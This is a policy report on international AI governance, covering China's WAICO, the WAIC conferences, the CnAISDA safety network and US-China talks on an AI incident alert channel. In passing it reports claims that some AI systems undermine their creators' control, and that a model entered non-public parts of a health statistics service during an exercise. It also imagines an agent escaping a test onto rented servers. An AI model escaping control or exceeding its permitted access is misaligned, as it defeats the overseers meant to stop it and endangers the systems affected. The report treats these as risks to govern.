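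WAICO's membership is strongest along China's borders and in Southeast Asia, where seven states have signed, including Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia, but not Singapore, Thailand or the Philippines. Only five of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean belong, and no Pacific island state does. The three European members, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, are all outside the European Union.

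The list covers much less of the world's AI development. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is not a member. Neither are Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Israel, which all have significant AI companies or laboratories. India is also absent, as are the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are spending heavily on data centers. The UN panel estimates that all countries other than the United States together hold only about a quarter of the world's supercomputing power, so WAICO's members can have no more than that, and most of what they have is in China.

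Members without large computers or laboratories can still benefit from WAICO, and may benefit the most. But the organization cannot set terms for frontier AI, because even a unanimous Council would reach only Chinese developers and a few smaller ones.

### The arguments over WAICO

A skeptic could dismiss all this as staged for appearances, since China held the signing ceremony on the eve of its own conference, with the UN secretary-general attending, before the organization had a leader. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations at the conference, yet only 29 states signed. The figure of 102 includes both states and organizations, so it doesn't show how many governments were asked to sign but did not. A better comparison is China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building,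 which had more than 140 co-sponsors. Supporting the same cause inside a Chinese-led organization evidently appealed to far fewer governments, at least in the first few months.

In reply, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state economic newspaper 经济日报, presents the speed of ratification as proof of China's sincerity, on the grounds that AI is moving too fast for governance to wait. Ratifying in less than four months shows that WAICO is more than a slogan. But ratifying was easy for China, since the organization was its own idea and will be based in Shanghai, its largest city. It would be better evidence if Brazil or Indonesia paid a contribution and sent good officials there.

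The same commentary's stronger argument for WAICO is about access. It says that governance is badly fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries are seriously underrepresented. The complaint about representation is fair, since the G7 includes none of WAICO's members and only ten countries were involved in the practical work on testing at Bletchley Park. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, oriented to developing countries, of the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD's principles. For Iran, Cuba, Belarus and Russia, which are under heavy Western sanctions, WAICO may be one of the few places outside the UN to discuss AI cooperation with a country that has a good deal to offer.

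The argument is weaker on fragmentation, because founding another body adds to the problem. China also objects to exclusive clubs because outsiders had no part in writing their rules, and the promise that any state can join WAICO does not fully answer that objection. A government that joins in 2028 will face a milder version of the same problem, since China and the first signatories will have settled the charter and working practices will already be established. However, it will be free to stay out, and WAICO has few rules so far.

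The risk of dependence is more serious. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of loans and construction abroad, and asks whether the open structure will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. The plan to match supply with demand gives some reason for this concern. Few members other than China can supply advanced models, chips or cloud services, so buyers who use WAICO will usually be matched with Chinese sellers. Officials who train on Chinese systems will also tend to write tenders that those systems can meet. Chinese-led standards could spread in these ways without a formal rule, and a ministry that has built its records, staff training and security checks around one supplier will find it expensive to switch.

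Open-weight models weaken the argument somewhat. A government that has downloaded a Chinese model can run it on its own computers and adapt it to local languages, and the developer cannot switch it off. Members also keep the right to buy from others, and some have joined American-led groups. Dependence is more likely to come from cloud contracts, equipment and maintenance than from the models. For many of the poorer members, the realistic alternative is an American supplier or very little AI, rather than an independent national AI industry.

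Sources agree less on what WAICO means for the UN. China Economic Review, summarizing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes a push to influence technology governance "outside the United Nations system". China's government says that WAICO will support the UN, and Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because WAICO is legally separate from the UN but its members are free to carry out UN goals. 孙 and 周 report only that WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN, so the two organizations had no settled arrangement in July.

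WAICO is most likely to harm the UN by competing with it for people and money. The two organizations offer capacity-building to the same countries, and both need those countries to send officials who understand AI. Lesotho and Dominica have few such officials, and those who go to Shanghai for a working group may not have time to prepare for the Dialogue in New York.

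## Conferences and expert exchanges on AI safety in China

Shanghai, which China later chose as the seat of WAICO, has hosted the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) since 2018. In 2024 the government added a meeting for ministers and officials from other countries. Chinese scientists and former diplomats also discuss frontier AI with foreign colleagues, sometimes during WAIC and sometimes in Geneva or Paris. These experts discuss how a model might escape control and how to test for it in more detail than ministers do, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

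### What a host decides

According to Tanner and colleagues, the organizers of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) are four ministries, the Shanghai government and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. These bodies decide which subjects get a main session. In 2024 the main forums covered global governance, industry and scientific frontiers. In 2025 the organizers added the first plenary on safety, titled "Development and Safety", and let a new network of Chinese institutes run it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the change in detail, but Concordia AI is itself a participant in WAIC, where it hosts a forum and publishes reports.

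The host government also decides which foreigners its leaders meet. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a Politburo member. Hinton's public speeches in Shanghai were mostly about frontier risks such as loss of control. The official summaries of the two meetings mention safety only in general terms, so outsiders do not know how much of his argument the officials heard.

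China has also used WAIC to publish policy. It released its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025 under WAIC's name rather than the central government's, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out. Responsibility for the 2026 plan is clearer because the NDRC and other departments issued it jointly, with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

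Chinese institutes use WAIC to launch their own measures of how well countries govern AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) said that a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, announced at that year's opening, would contribute to "widely accepted global frameworks". A year later the center presented an AI governance index at WAIC. Its *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) ranked China second and described it as the only major developing country among the leaders. The next day, Tsinghua University launched a separate draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries. Such rankings can influence what governments count as good policy, but only if people outside China use them, and many will be wary of a Chinese index that places China near the top.

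### WAIC in 2025 and 2026

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening speaker | Premier Li Qiang, for the second year in a row | Xi Jinping, attending in person for the first time |
| Governments | More than 30 countries and international organizations at the ministers' meeting | About 80 at the equivalent meeting; 102 at the conference as a whole |
| Forums | More than 100 | Nearly 160 |
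| Safety events | First safety plenary; 16 forums on safety and governance | A closed-door dialogue on frontier AI, a forum on frontier and agent safety, and other sessions on agents |
| Americans named in accounts | Academics and former technology executives | Academics, consultants and think tank researchers; members of a US delegation |
| Main documents | Thirteen-point action plan; revised company pledge | WAICO agreement; NDRC action plan; internet regulator's initiative on AI agents |

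Foreign attendance at WAIC has grown quickly. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the conference as almost exclusively domestic before 2025. In 2026 the Shanghai government counted 432 foreign speakers among 1,568 experts, a little over a quarter. The number of delegations at the ministers' meeting more than doubled in a year. Xi's presence and the WAICO signing the day before probably explain part of that increase, so attendance may fall in a year without either.

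American participation is harder to establish. Concordia AI's account of the 2025 conference mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company, but no serving US official. Tsinghua University reported that members of a US delegation attended a closed-door session on frontier AI in 2026, but did not say whether any of them worked for the government. The accounts of both conferences by Concordia AI, the Shanghai government and American attendees name no serving executive of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as a speaker. France had brought executives from all three companies to the G7 a month before the 2026 conference. China can attract many ministers from countries that buy AI, but it has had less success with the companies whose models most concern safety researchers.

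Safety had a more prominent place on the conference program in 2025, although Concordia AI counted only one more forum on safety and governance than the year before (16, up from 15). There is no comparable count for 2026, but Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, found safety and governance prominent throughout that year's conference, from high-level forums to Xi's speech.

### What the safety sessions discussed

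Two speakers stood out in 2025 because of their access to the government. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI that directs its own training might develop beyond what people can predict or control. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body that tests models and helps write standards. He warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The safety plenary's most concrete result was a new version of the voluntary company pledge, which added five signatories and a promise to take part in international safety exchanges.

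AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, dominated many of the 2026 sessions. Samm Sacks of New America wrote in DigiChina's collection of comments that participants asked whether agents should have legal liability, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal, and which standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. Concordia AI's forum covered open weights and AI that improves itself. Its speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

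Two American visitors to the 2026 conference describe different impressions in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Paul Triolo saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025 and a maturing group of institutions that can discuss frontier risks in technical detail. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly means security and control of information. He found that companies treat safety as a legal obligation and give little priority to loss of control. He therefore expects cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI to be easier than cooperation on AI that escapes control.

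Triolo and Graylin were partly describing different people. Triolo concentrated on evaluators and university institutes, whose job is to study these risks, while Graylin reported on developers and officials. An institute that takes loss of control seriously may have no power over a company that does not. Several of Graylin's contacts also argued that American chip controls make safety worse because a laboratory short of computing power will do less testing. That is plausible, but these contacts also want the controls lifted, and a company with more chips could use them all for training.

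The most practical idea came from a session on very advanced AI, where speakers argued that China and the United States could cooperate without common laws if they shared terms and procedures. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules and signals to prevent collisions between the American and Soviet navies. For AI, this would mean a shared classification of incidents, a common reporting form and agreed thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent, though this was still a proposal when the conference ended.

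### APEC ministers in Chengdu

As the 2026 host of APEC, China had a second chance to set an agenda that month. Its plan for the meetings, APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assigned host ministries and listed expected documents two months ahead. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who had represented Xi at the Paris summit, opened the ministers' meeting in Chengdu on July 23, and Industry Minister Li Lecheng chaired it.

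The joint statement (APEC, 2026) devotes one of its 18 paragraphs mainly to risk. Ministers acknowledged "data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI" and expressed deep concern about scams in particular. They did not mention frontier models, testing before release or loss of control, although Xi had raised loss of control in Shanghai six days earlier. To address risk, they agreed to encourage awareness, innovation and the exchange of good practice.

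The CAC, China's internet regulator, hosted a separate forum on AI the next day. Although the CAC is behind China's framework on AI risks, APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was putting AI to use, rather than building more powerful models. The closing APEC statement encourages members to "consider policies that address risks", but the only follow-up on AI policy it schedules is further policy dialogues within an existing APEC group.

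China had less control over these texts than over a WAIC document, because APEC works by consensus and the United States is a member. In 2026 a State Department spokesperson said that China's vision for AI governance "seeks to enable authoritarian repression", according to The Express Tribune (2026), but American officials still took part in the APEC process. China got support for open-source models and training. The forum's statement also praises "market-oriented" policies, and the ministers made technology sharing voluntary and subject to mutually acceptable terms, which suits Washington. A stronger paragraph on risk would have needed American consent, but nothing in the published material suggests that China asked for one.

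### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) ran the 2025 safety plenary. It debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and an industrial research center under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name refers to a "research network", which is more accurate than "association".

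*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the main study of the CnAISDA network, draws on dozens of interviews and finds that the network's primary job is to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, with the cooperation of the companies that built them. CnAISDA had no testing function of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its leading figures were already known abroad, such as Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

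Several members do test models separately. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and its 2026 round covers coding models, AI smartphones and agents, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory maintains OpenCompass, which compares Chinese and foreign models on hundreds of benchmarks. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be judging its competitors.

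China had good reasons to build a body for foreign contact first. Other governments were setting up institutes that worked together, and nobody had a clear claim to represent China among them. A network let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions and placed no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues conclude that official support came mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions, while many of the experts involved seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. The government's exact role was unclear until July 2025, when an NDRC official said publicly that the founders had acted "with the support of the government".

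Triolo thinks foreign observers were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology among several bodies. That explains the design, but foreigners still face a practical difficulty. If a British tester finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, CnAISDA can pass on the message but has no known power to make the developer respond.

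### The network of safety institutes

CnAISDA was built to meet foreign AI safety institutes, which already have their own network. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and left China out. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as positioned to join.

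It has not received one. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the group's priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. The network kept the same ten members.

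Politics explains China's absence from the network better than its unusual structure does. Structure cannot be the main obstacle, because Canada and France also built their institutes from coalitions of existing bodies and both are members. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which says that its international work should reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A member with that aim is unlikely to invite Beijing. There is also a reasonable security argument for keeping China out of some of the work, because a detailed test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons or hacking can itself be useful to an attacker.

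China's exclusion from the network puts it at a greater disadvantage as the network produces more. Members completed their first guide to good practice for independent testers at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping conditions comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and recording results. Chinese testers can follow the guide because it is public, but Chinese institutes had no formal part in writing it. The network plans to work next on agents, a subject Chinese researchers discussed at length in Shanghai that month.

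### Scientists' dialogues and international reports

Chinese and Western scientists have stayed in contact even though their governments' institutes have not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and the West. Their fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before WAIC. The participants called on developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, on governments to agree on verifiable "red lines" for AI behavior, and on funders to support designs that are safe from the start. Earlier statements from the dialogues had treated the worst dangers as largely in the future, but the Shanghai participants said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

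The signatories give the statement some weight. They include Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Fu Ying; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council; a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun; and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. But none of them could bind a government, and the co-founder's signature does not bind StepFun.

Chinese experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The first full edition, in January 2025, listed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on its panel of government-nominated experts and Yao among its senior advisers. On July 6, 2026, the report's lead writer, Stephen Clare, spoke in Geneva at an event that Tsinghua organized with a Swiss institute during the UN Dialogue, and a Chinese diplomat also took part. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's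 *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue* (2026), Xue asked for "safe zones" in which scientists could work together on AI safety regardless of disputes between their governments. He objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality, which is a fair description of how the network of institutes treats Chinese testers, though he did not name the network.

The World Internet Conference offers another route to foreign experts. Its November 2025 report on a UN-centered safety framework, by Zeng and colleagues, lists contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Southampton and Munich, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions. The report cites OECD data showing that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Along with its safety proposals, it presents China's case against American policy, criticizing export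 controls and a "zero-sum game mindset". The conference's think tank program followed in April 2026 with a paper on evaluating AI, but China Telecom's research staff led the work (Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Cognitive Alignment · Scenario Deepening · Ecological Collaboration* (2026)).

### What the exchanges have led to

The clearest result of these exchanges is that Chinese and Western specialists now classify AI risks in much the same way. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI research that runs without human control. American developers' safety policies use many of the same categories. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against its warning thresholds. Yao's shorter list at the 2026 conference consisted of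 misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", the weakening of people's own thinking.

CnAISDA is partly a product of international exchange. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI in the late 2010s and gained standing at home when foreigners invited them to Bletchley Park and asked them to sign statements on extinction risk. The British and American institutes, once created, gave them a model to adapt. This history is good evidence that ideas about frontier risk can spread between countries without a treaty, but weaker evidence that those ideas change how companies behave.

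Joint testing has advanced much less. CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue at WAIC on July 18, 2026, on evaluating frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. They discussed whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards, and a researcher presented a scale for rating how mature a developer's safety work is. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports no agreed text and no plan for a joint test. Tsinghua had held a similar roundtable in Geneva ten days earlier with more than 40 senior participants. Tsinghua I-AIIG's communiqué from that event also records topics and speakers but no decision.

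CAICT made a more specific offer that month at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. It launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which asks organizations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. A workshop at the summit on July 8 covered common indicators and routes to international standards, according to Future Ethics (2026). The ITU is a sensible place to try this because China is a full member and the ITU already has a group working on benchmarks. But the launch was an invitation, and it will matter more when a foreign institute contributes a test or two laboratories publish results for the same model.

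It is harder still to show that experts' texts have influenced governments. In July 2025 Concordia AI, Tsinghua, Oxford researchers and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. A year later Xi called for an early warning system. The scientists' Shanghai statement said that some models already undermine human control, and China's official risk framework said much the same in September 2026. In both cases experts raised the idea before the government did, and several of them advise the government, so influence is quite possible. But officials could also have read the same published experiments as the scientists, and the government does not say where it got either idea.

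Graylin suggests starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognize, since neither requires much trust. Some of the groundwork exists, including the glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua compiled. Experts could probably finish a first draft in a few months, but only the two governments can decide to use it when an incident occurs.

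## Talks between China and the United States

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other. Neither has published rules for the channel, and they use different names for the accompanying dialogue. A shared vocabulary for AI incidents would be most useful to these two governments.

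### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two readouts. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China wanted the UN at the center of global governance, but the United States did not endorse this.

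There are two explanations for why the talks went no further. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on who took part. Generalists from the White House, the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry ran the channel, and it did not survive the change of American president because no institution with technical capacity or authority over frontier models had a stake in it.

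These explanations are compatible. TC260's first framework, published four months later, shows that some Chinese specialists took loss of control seriously. But the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, and it may have treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington.

The Geneva channel's one lasting result came indirectly, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that November that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Trump's administration initially showed little interest in a safety dialogue, and the two sides' exchanges about AI mostly concerned chips.

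### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover. The White House made no matching announcement, so the American account comes from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

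Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, probably helped bring the two sides back together. Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the model's limited release seems to have changed the administration's view of frontier AI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, also cited Mythos in an essay published on the day Trump arrived.

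Chinese experts mostly wanted a modest agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed similar topics but warned that China would not let the United States alone define the terms for assessing risk.

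Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 7, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that the two countries were in contact about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20 for the eighth round of trade talks and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, 2026, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). A day later, China had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

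Bessent gave CNBC a more definite account, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and a hotline, and that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. China's commerce ministry gave a briefer account. Securities Times' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that its spokesman said on September 24 that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. He did not mention a hotline.

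The two governments' accounts were much more alike after Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government published a list of results, and the sentences on AI are almost identical, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording this time. Both announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

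The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The difference could matter if someone reads the text literally, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to those systems would not cover any incident so far.

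Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House text on AI, as quoted by The Korea Times, contains no such promise. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

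### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American agenda at a dinner in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to set up the alert channel and to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and to manage their differences, but Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports nothing from him about testing or incidents.

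Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the APEC summit of November 18 and 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said afterward that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump also told the other APEC leaders he opposed robust regulation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to rules that many governments write together but not to an understanding with the one country he regards as a competitor.

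| Meeting | Both governments reported | China alone reported | The United States alone reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive discussion | Its objection to American restrictions | Its concern about misuse, including by China |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents discussed AI | A formal agreement to start a dialogue | A planned protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
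| New York, September 2026 | An exchange on AI during trade talks | That this was the first dialogue | A hotline and a list of risks to discuss |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange in November and an incident channel | A promise to prevent misuse jointly | Agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents discussed AI | AI must stay under human control | Some joint guardrails; an understanding on military decisions |

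The two governments have held the dialogue at least once. China's commerce ministry counted the September exchange as the first, and both governments' lists refer to the "next" one. It was due in November, but on the eve of the APEC summit neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It remains unconfirmed whether officials held a working session in Shenzhen alongside the presidents' meeting. The presidents' conversation would be a poor substitute for one, because comparing methods of testing models requires specialists.

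### How an incident channel would work

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. A few months before the September agreement, Karson and Koh published the most detailed design for such a channel and called it provisional.

They define an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include an agent that its operators cannot stop, the theft of a frontier model's weights by a criminal group, and a hijacked system that attacks power grids in several countries. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not qualify. They would also leave out hostile acts that one government blames on the other, because arguments over blame would soon make the channel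 unusable.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel, since it already operates a center for exchanging notices about nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, would supply the technical knowledge. China's counterpart could be the Foreign Ministry, with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), or the CAC itself.

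If an American developer discovered that an agent had escaped from a test and was running on rented servers in Shanghai, it would tell CAISI, whose staff would check the facts. The State Department would then send a notice in an agreed format, stating when the escape began, which systems it affects, what the agent is doing and how to stop it. The CAC would contact the company that owns the servers, and Beijing would confirm receipt and report what it found. The notice would contain no intelligence and no verdict on who was at fault. A Chinese developer's incident would follow the same path in reverse.

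This procedure can fail at several points, the first of which is the developer. A government can pass on only what it knows, and Karson and Koh concede that both countries have weak domestic systems for reporting incidents. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a company learns of such an event late, or keeps it quiet for a few weeks, the government can't use the channel to send a warning in the hours when it would help most.

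Officials must then decide whether the event is serious enough to report. A low threshold would produce too many notices for anyone to read carefully, while a high one would let each side withhold events that embarrass it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, identifies where to set the threshold as the main open question and says that China will not accept one set by the United States alone.

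A hotline also depends on the recipient answering. According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate military telephone link require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for software that can copy itself in minutes. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and exchange routine messages on it, so that staff know one another before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

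Finally, the recipient has to believe the notice. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack because the two countries lack shared criteria. A notice would reduce that danger but not remove it, since a government that had launched a cyberattack might also call it an accident. Technical detail would make a notice more credible but could also reveal how a model breaks into systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited information that is not sensitive. That would be enough for a warning, but perhaps not to convince a suspicious recipient.

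### Who can test and who can negotiate

Bessent leads the American side because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks he runs. His department has little experience with frontier models and a small staff for this work. The government's largest group of model testers is at CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but cannot stop a release or negotiate with a foreign government. Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries.

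CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, so they would be useful in talks about nuclear, chemical or biological misuse. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome an American spy agency to early talks.

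China has the same problem, with at least as many bodies involved. The CAC shares responsibility for AI with the ministries for industry and science, and the security services and the army have their own interests. None is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks, and CnAISDA cannot take on that role without its own testers. In October, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the department responsible, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

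Unlike the Geneva diplomats, trade officials Bessent and He Lifeng can take a proposal straight to their presidents, and they obtained an agreed text within a week of their meeting. They will need other people for the next steps. A trained duty officer can forward a warning, but comparing how each country tests models requires testers on both sides who are allowed to discuss their methods. Asia Society expects the work to take one to two years and to produce several linked arrangements, starting with risks that both governments already recognize, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse.

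Bureaucracy does not fully explain the slow start, as Asia Society acknowledges. Either president could appoint a delegation of specialists in a week if he wanted one badly enough. Mistrust also contributed, as did Trump's stated worry that guardrails would cause the United States to lose its lead.

### Chip controls as bargaining material

The United States has tried to keep its limits on chip sales out of these talks. According to Fudan University, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in May that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion" in Beijing. The subject stayed off the agenda in New York in September. Chinese officials had raised export controls in Geneva, and state media still raise them. Two days after Bessent's speech in November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation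 on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

Supporters of using chips as leverage point to the large American lead in computing power. Chinese developers want American chips, so Washington could offer them in return for commitments it can check, such as withholding a model that fails a safety test. On this view, relaxing export controls just to improve the tone of talks would waste the best leverage the United States has. The controls also slow Chinese competitors, which in theory gives American companies more time to work on safety. Those who doubt that Beijing would keep a promise on AI have a further reason to keep the controls until China has acted.

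It is uncertain how much leverage chip export controls give the United States over China. Trump said after the May summit that China had chosen not to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own". If China does not want the chips, it is unlikely to concede much for access to them. There is also little sign that American companies use their lead to slow down, and the controls may reduce safety testing in China, as Graylin heard there.

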